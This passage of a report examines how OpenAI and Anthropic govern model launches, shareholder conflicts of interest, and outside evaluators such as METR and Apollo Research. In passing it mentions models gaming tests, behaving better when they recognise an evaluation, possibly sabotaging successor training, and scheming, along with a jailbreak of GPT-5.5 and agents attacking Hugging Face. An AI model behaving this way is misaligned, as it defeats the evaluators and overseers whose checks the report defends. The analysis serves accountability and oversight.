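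The safeguards may have been good enough. They included isolated test environments, tighter protection of the model's files and more monitoring, which would have been hard to specify in full in April 2025, when OpenAI last revised the framework. But people have little reason to make a rule lenient when they write it before knowing which product it will block. If they write it once the model is finished, they can see how each requirement would affect the launch, and motivated reasoning can influence both the standard and the judgement of whether the model meets it.

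OpenAI's legally enforceable promises are also weaker than its voluntary ones. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while in the new framework OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts.

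OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so it has not withdrawn the stronger promises. But California can penalise it only for breaking the newer framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum next to the value of a major launch. In a policy statement calling for public standards, OpenAI acknowledges that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

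### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer normally decides on launches together with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The officer also oversees whether the company follows its safety policy and devotes enough resources to it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the version of the policy they assessed whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. One person can't do both properly, because an officer who has approved a launch is a poor independent check on that approval.

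In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, who, like Amodei, is a co-founder. Both people who had to approve a launch were then founders with large shareholdings. By Saunders's standard, both would have had a conflict of interest even without the shares, because they had put years of work into the company.

Anthropic gave its staff better protection than OpenAI did. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, employees could report breaches anonymously to the officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to impose agreements that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

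Of all the parts of Anthropic's structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the least to gain from a launch, because its trustees hold no shares in the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, the trustees can choose a majority of the company's directors. The assessed policy also entitled them to see a launch decision and the safeguards report behind it before the launch.

The trust sees launch decisions, but its explicit approval is necessary only when the case for launching relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models. A trustee who objected to any other launch would have to persuade Amodei, or persuade fellow trustees to appoint directors who might overrule or replace him. Appointing directors gives the trust a lot of influence over the company's direction, but it is too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

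Shareholders may also be able to weaken the trust. Anthropic's 2023 terms allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the company's share offering in November 2026, the trust's independence depends partly on how votes are divided among founders, early investors and the public. Investors who bought shares for profit have little reason to defend a body that might delay a product, though thousands of small shareholders would find it hard to organise a supermajority.

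Neither Anthropic's board nor the trust is known to have stopped a launch, but this is only weak evidence that neither has. Kolter's account of the delays at OpenAI became public because a lawsuit went to trial, and Anthropic has had no equivalent trial.

### How the published policies scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, Anthropic scored highest, at 49%, and the median was 20%. OpenAI scored 35% in the paper's results table, though the discussion gives 39%. Google DeepMind scored 11%.

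The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals, because OpenAI and Anthropic are strong in different places:

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officer responsible for risk | 0% | 75% |
| Committee that advises on risk | 90% | 10% |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 50% | 25% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% |
| Oversight body besides the board | 0% | 75% |
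| Internal audit | 0% | 25% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 25% | 90% |

OpenAI has the better committees, while Anthropic has a named officer, a separate trust and stronger protection for dissenters. Each could improve by copying what the other does better. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every governance criterion would score 75%, so most of the missing measures already exist somewhere in the industry.

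The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They also involve judgement and can go out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy during the study and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, although it explained the change at length. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit, but the reviews it promised would check whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

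None of the governance criteria covers whether the people who approve a launch own shares, so a company could get full marks even if those people's wealth depended on the product.

### Shares as a conflict of interest

Neither company keeps shareholders out of its launch decisions. Anthropic's policy sets conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers but leaves the decision to the chief executive, who owns part of the company. OpenAI pays its staff, including the members of its Safety Advisory Group, partly in equity.

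The nearest thing to an exclusion rule is in the charter of OpenAI's company. On safety and security matters, its directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" except the mission. The rule restricts directors' motives but doesn't bar anyone from taking part in a decision. The attorneys general could enforce it if a director openly argued for a launch on the grounds of profit. But a director engaged in motivated reasoning would sincerely believe the mission required the launch, and so would break the rule without knowing it.

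Even OpenAI's nonprofit has a large financial stake. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards speed. Committee members don't profit personally, because the money is for charity, but wanting to fund a good cause can also bias people's judgement.

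Owners would suffer from a disaster too, which is a common argument for letting them decide. That risk should make them more careful than someone who shared only in the profits, but a shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth.

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a launch would add $50 billion. A disaster would wipe out the company and do another $4.5 trillion of harm to other people. The shareholders would gain $50 billion without a disaster and lose $500 billion with one, so they gain on average if the risk of disaster is below about 9% (50/550). For society as a whole, which would lose $5 trillion in a disaster, the limit is just under 1% (50/5,050) if the company's gain is the only benefit counted. The shareholders' limit doesn't depend on how much they own. An employee with 0.01% of the company would gain $5 million or lose $50 million, which gives the same 9% (5/55).

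Stock options can make this worse. If an employee has options to buy shares at today's price, a successful launch makes the options valuable, while a disaster only takes away the chance of a future profit. Ownership therefore protects the public less against the catastrophes that these safety policies are mainly meant to prevent than against small disasters, where the company pays for most of the damage.

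### Who could decide instead

Saunders would accept some shareholders taking part in the decision, as long as the people deciding don't all have vast amounts of money or power at stake. He also wants independent parties to check the company's case for bias, and risky decisions to have as much outside authority behind them as circumstances allow. Anthropic's trustees and Kolter's committee at OpenAI partly meet these standards, but the trustees rarely have to approve a launch, and the committee's other members also serve on the company's board.

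The stronger objection to strict exclusion is that too few people who own no shares have the necessary expertise. The FDA has had trouble filling its advisory committees even though it can recruit from universities and hospitals across the country, and far fewer people understand frontier AI.

This objection applies much more to testing a model than to the final vote. A company needs many specialists to run the tests and explain the results, and they can keep their shares. Only a handful of people need to vote on the launch, and they have to understand an argument about risk but don't have to produce it. A company could pay them well in cash and require them to hold no shares in it or its competitors. The remaining danger is that these voters would depend on shareholding staff for all their information.

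*How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, covers the choices involved in setting one up. An internal board gets information easily, but management can disband it. An external board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding, though it may have to wait longer for information. The worst legal penalty for ignoring those decisions would be liability for breach of contract, which a rich company might accept. Members with a conflict of interest must abstain, and a single conflict matters more on a small board.

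These arrangements can fail easily, as earlier boards at Google and Axon did. Google closed an advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations, a form of protest that a board can use only once, drew attention to the plan.

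Meta's Oversight Board, the only board Schuett and colleagues found whose decisions are binding, can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Those decisions are much easier to reverse than the launch of a major model, so Meta gave up less by accepting binding rulings than an AI company would. Meta funds the board through a trust, several years in advance, so it can't easily cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. The board had about $20 million a year.

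OpenAI's committee has less protection, because the company it oversees is supposed to provide the nonprofit's staff and resources under an unpublished agreement. The nonprofit could hire its own specialists instead. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, mostly on charitable work. A budget the size of the Oversight Board's would be 2% of that.

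## METR's risk reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic's directors and trustees can read the company's case for a launch, but its own staff write it. Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit, check parts of the case and publish an opinion. METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and became independent around the end of 2023.

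METR can't stop a launch and can influence one only through what it tells Anthropic privately or says in public. In just over a year, Anthropic showed METR much more information and gave up its veto over METR's main reports, but it also cut far more of the evidence from what METR published.

### The pilot review

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions its models might take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. On 20 August it gave the unredacted draft to a small team at METR, which published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that October.

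METR also saw a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger level for autonomy. It then sent Anthropic a list of the assumptions its own judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. This is a good method, because people who haven't read the official answer can't repeat it. But METR had done only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

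METR's questions did lead Anthropic to find a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' chain of thought. Such pressure can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic dealt with many of these, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor problems, some of them new. METR still thought Anthropic was overconfident that its tests would have revealed harmful tendencies in Opus 4, but agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

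Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information before publication and changed nothing. Anthropic had also made small cuts to its own public report, mostly to details of training, and METR thought these struck a reasonable balance between secrecy and openness.

### A weak argument for a correct conclusion

METR's next review, in March 2026, covered the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again read an unredacted report (METR, 2026). It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR still accepted that the risk was very low. Later that month, it published the results of a more direct check. One of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found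 several new weaknesses.

The review in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. The survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

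METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests. This matters because a company that reaches the right answer with a poor argument may use the same argument for a later launch when the answer is wrong.

Some of METR's non-public evidence came from its March review. For that review, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public sabotage report and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report on automated research, so it published two reviews, one of the original report and one that anticipated the changes. It recommended the review of the original, so readers can still see how strong Anthropic's case was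 before an outsider criticised it.

### Four companies at once

All these reviews started from a document Anthropic had written. In late 2025 METR (2025) announced that it also wanted to assess whole companies at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time. Such assessments suit risks that arise before any launch, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was still testing.

A trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the AI agents these companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

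The companies took part voluntarily, so one that disliked the emerging findings could leave. If the evaluator were not allowed to announce the departure, readers would not know that a company had dropped out, and results from only the remaining companies would make the industry look safer than it is.

### From a veto to employee-like access

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started to receive this access. Six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive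 information, but it can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Five days later, METR published a review conducted under the old terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report from August and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

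Even an unused veto makes a review less informative. Readers can't tell whether the company blocked other, less favourable reviews, and reviewers who want to be published have a reason to soften their criticism before the company sees it.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The embedded team's first big subject was AI speeding up the development of more capable AI, a concern METR had raised in May. Such acceleration may lead a company to build dangerously capable AI before its tests and safeguards are ready. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

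METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before then.

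| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

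METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but that much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers. The speed-up may be smaller on messier work. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which matches METR's central estimate but omits the uncertainty.

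METR had not expected this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors), Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial speed-up.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report three months earlier, Anthropic had publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning threshold. According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress in overall capabilities must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research is the cause.

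METR had read the private version of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from this version's numbers that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

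The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. METR's later estimate from the index, for example, was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

Anthropic's public wording was therefore defensible as a description of its best estimate, and the company had some reason to think that estimate was too high. But the wording hid how close the decision was, because it omitted the sentence in which Anthropic admitted that it might already be over the threshold. A sharp threshold encourages this kind of motivated reasoning, since a very small difference in judgement decides whether the company has to report crossing it.

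METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works for METR but was giving her personal opinion, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

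Whether Cotra is right depends partly on definitions. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may also differ from the period the policy refers to. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.8 times the old rate. That would fall just short of the threshold if the policy required AI alone to double the pace, but according to Cotra's summary, AI only has to be a plausible explanation for the doubling.

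Anthropic changed its wording in early November, when it wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's questions may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic's lawyers also had reason to be careful, because a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such a filing.

### What redactions leave for readers

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is credible because a rival would learn a lot from data on what limits Anthropic's research, but the same data would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Mowshowitz regretted that the cuts included the analysis of possible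 bottlenecks.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the index is only part of METR's case, so flaws in the index are not enough to refute the conclusion. They also know roughly what to ask for if they want to check it. Without the right to disclose redactions, METR would have had to present the weaker public evidence as if it were the whole argument.

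But readers can't assess the redacted evidence from a description of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same data. Unlike the pollution readings in Gujarat, this evidence is not available for anyone outside Anthropic and METR to re-check.

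The cuts in 2025 had been small, and few of them affected METR's judgement. As METR learned more that competitors would want to know, readers saw a smaller share of its evidence. They could evaluate most of the argument in the pilot review, but for the November assessment they mainly have to trust METR.

Others could check METR's interpretation without giving Anthropic's secrets to its rivals. A second evaluator could have the same access as METR and state publicly whether it agrees. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

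### How independent METR is

METR's funding supports its independence. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR's rule is stricter than the one Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors, who could take fees from the companies they audit, within limits.

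METR does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. In the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published on 16 September, Gyges (2026) argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment, even though METR would never resell them. METR could answer much of this objection by paying for the tokens it uses in research unrelated to the company it is assessing.

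Gyges also describes an indirect financial link between METR and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and it funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly ended this link, but points out that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

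If that $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of the total. METR could survive without it. Gyges has found a gap in METR's rule on donations, which, as METR summarises it, covers people who work for AI companies but doesn't mention people who invest in them.

METR's own managers decide whom it hires, promotes and dismisses, which gives its staff much more freedom than Boeing's reviewers had. But METR needs companies to give it access, so it has a reason not to offend them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which were done in partnership with the developer. METR did the other three, all of Chinese models, without the developers' involvement.

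**Information.** METR has seen more of Anthropic's research process than any other outside evaluator is known to have seen. But, as Lorica pointed out, it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models in the November assessment. It also relied on figures that Anthropic had collected. In 2025 it had been unable to directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into each new model.

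**Social ties.** METR is weakest on this test. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". According to the disclosure, METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Disclosure is useful, but it has the weakness that Cain and colleagues found in their coin-jar experiments. A reader who learns about "strong social ties" doesn't know how much to discount the findings. Disclosure would help more if METR stated whether the people who wrote a particular assessment had close friends or former partners at Anthropic, and whether it had kept anyone off the team for that reason.

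### Bank examiners and auditors

In his essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison holds for access. A supervisor who works inside a bank can see problems that never appear in its published accounts, and METR's six employees at Anthropic may have a similar advantage.

Gyges thinks the comparison is so misleading that it amounts to a lie. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank can't opt out of supervision. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can do no more than publish what it finds. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have given a professional auditor enforceable powers by contract.

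The essay also compares METR with financial auditors, who must meet legal standards of independence. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have a conflict of interest, and a similar history between the two firms' managers would matter too. Gyges believes METR would probably have to recuse itself under such rules. Anthropic's rule on reviewers' close relationships doesn't cover friendships or past relationships, which worry Gyges most.

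Gyges's other objection is that METR is too small. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges exaggerates in joking that METR may have only a few relevant staff, since its website lists 27 technical staff. But the underlying point is sound, because two and a half full-time people can investigate one question about Anthropic in eleven weeks but can't follow what the whole company does.

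No direct reply from METR or Anthropic has become prominent, but some people at METR share part of the criticism. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published nine days after Gyges's essay, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed standards, but AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR also explained that these had been informal pilots and that nobody should consider the models audited.

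If Cotra is right, replacing METR with an accounting firm would remove the social ties, but the harder problem would remain because the firm would have no standard to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, is the most developed proposal for such a standard. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. METR had eleven weeks and worked with data that Anthropic supplied, which is far from the top level.

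METR already meets several of the proposal's other conditions, including access to non-public records and staff. Its main shortfall is that it has not adopted the proposal's rule of drawing an adverse inference from a company's unjustified refusal to provide information, although it can tell readers that information is missing.

The November assessment, which came out after Gyges's essay, is some evidence that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic. METR told the public that the company had probably understated how close it was to its own threshold. But Anthropic had some reason to welcome this finding. Amodei had already argued that AI was speeding up AI research and that the industry should slow down. The share offering was also two weeks away, and investors might be impressed by a company that was improving its products twice as fast.

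In its reviews of October 2025, March 2026, May 2026 and November 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed each time that the risk was low. METR may well have been right, but we can't tell from these reviews whether Anthropic would keep giving access to an evaluator who also disagreed with its conclusion. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to launch would be a much harder test, and METR has not yet published one about Anthropic.

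### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats, and with the consulting company Accenture. It is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

Using more evaluators should reduce dependence on METR's judgement, and SecureBio and Accenture probably have different blind spots from METR's. SecureBio's specialists know much more about biology. Accenture has hundreds of thousands of employees, which answers Gyges's objection about numbers, and its staff are less likely to belong to the small social world of AI safety researchers.

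Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to help large businesses adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. Because Accenture sells services built around Claude, it has a commercial reason to want Claude to seem safe. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

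Accenture could pass a test based only on the share of its revenue that comes from work connected with Claude. It earns around $70 billion a year, so even several billion dollars of such work would be less than the 10% limit that some professions set for a single client. But the people who run the partnership may still care about it a great deal. Accenture would need to keep its evaluators out of those people's reporting line and make sure that the evaluators' bonuses and promotions don't depend on selling Claude.

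EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would be especially valuable with evaluators like these, because if SecureBio and METR both ran the same test on the same model, a difference between their results would reveal a mistake or bias that a list of their financial and social ties could not.

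## Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI gives its outside assessors less access than METR now has at Anthropic. Until recently, most tested models shortly before release. In November 2026 the company announced agreements with four organisations that will also study how it trains and monitors its models.

### Testing just before a launch

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and METR published its test results the same day. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with them than with earlier models such as o1. METR noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and expected that more testing effort would have produced higher scores.

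A rushed test usually makes a model look safer than it is. Testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability, so a low score after a few days may only mean that they ran out of time.

OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a set of answers from AI companies about their safety practices, OpenAI wrote that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3 (copies of the model saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. Early checkpoints give testers more time, but later training can change the model.

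Once a company has set a launch date, it can respond to test results only with changes it has time to make, unless it delays the launch. Suppose outside testers get a model three weeks before launch and take two weeks to find a serious fault. Retraining the model would take three weeks, and retesting it would take another. With one week left, the company can either delay by three weeks or keep the date and add a filter that blocks the worst requests, and everyone who wants the launch will hope that the filter is enough.

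In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. It then released the model although the Institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the company had no obligation to listen to the Institute. The late test probably made the model safer, but the public had to take OpenAI's word that it was safe enough.

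Outsiders can have more influence if they review a company's methods early. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make them by retraining them. Assessors spent several weeks reviewing this work, and OpenAI changed its method in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

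Apollo Research argues that testing only the final model comes too late, even if the testers have plenty of time. A model may do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things a test of the model can't measure, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

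### The old rules on publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms that assessors accepted before the new agreements. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined. Payment never depended on the results.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Anything they discovered by using a model was confidential if the model was still unreleased when they wanted to publish. An assessor who found something alarming therefore couldn't warn the public before the launch unless OpenAI agreed. The contract terms were also confidential, so an assessor couldn't freely explain these limits to readers.

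OpenAI approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. As with Anthropic's former veto over METR's reviews, readers can't tell from the approved reports whether OpenAI blocked others.

### Four agreements

On 12 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

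Apollo Research explained its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce explained its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions of the other two organisations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | What misbehaviour did OpenAI miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
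| Staff and time | Six people for four months | Two planned assessments, the first covering one training run | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's platform |
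| Payment | Usual policy is to charge a market rate | None | None, but OpenAI pays for computing | Looks like contract work, according to Mowshowitz |
| Publication | Two public reports | Public findings, subject to redaction | One public report, on released models only | Some findings as the work progresses |
| Main audience | The public | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI's researchers |

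METR's agreement is a clear improvement on its six-day investigation in August, which began with records that OpenAI had selected. METR can now set its own priorities within the training run and take its own samples. OpenAI still chose the run, but its largest run is a sensible place to start.

Transluce's project could reveal gaps in testing, such as the lack of a sycophancy test for GPT-4o. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce can publish the refusal and explain how it affected the conclusions.

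Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to independent evaluation, because its findings are mainly for the people who train the models. According to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good without being bought. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but OpenAI remains a possible customer or buyer.

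### Conflicts and cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocol for the new assessments includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Without a cooling-off period, an assessor who hoped to work at OpenAI soon afterward would have a reason to avoid displeasing its managers.

Rules about individuals don't remove the conflicts of interest of the organisation that employs them. Transluce, for example, takes no payment, but it hopes to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 and is still negotiating the details. A harsh first report could make that negotiation harder.

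Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in Apollo's evaluation of it. OpenAI has no such rule for the executives who approve its launches. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from the companies it evaluates, but it generally asks them for a market-rate fee because it wants evaluation to become an established industry like auditing. These fees make Apollo more dependent on its clients than METR is.

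Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI creates a less obvious conflict. The two organizations tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. This gives Apollo's staff useful experience, but they may find it harder to notice flaws in methods they have already studied and written about with OpenAI's researchers.

### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

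According to Apollo's own statement, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Press accounts are less precise and give OpenAI broader power over what assessors publish. For example, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the company may remove confidential information from Apollo's final report.

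OpenAI is not allowed to keep a finding out of Apollo's reports merely because it is embarrassing. But if the finding is also confidential, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence for it. If Apollo found that a particular reward had taught a model to hide its mistakes, for example, OpenAI could fairly say that the design of the reward was a trade secret. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and say how the cuts affected it, but readers would have to trust Apollo about the evidence.

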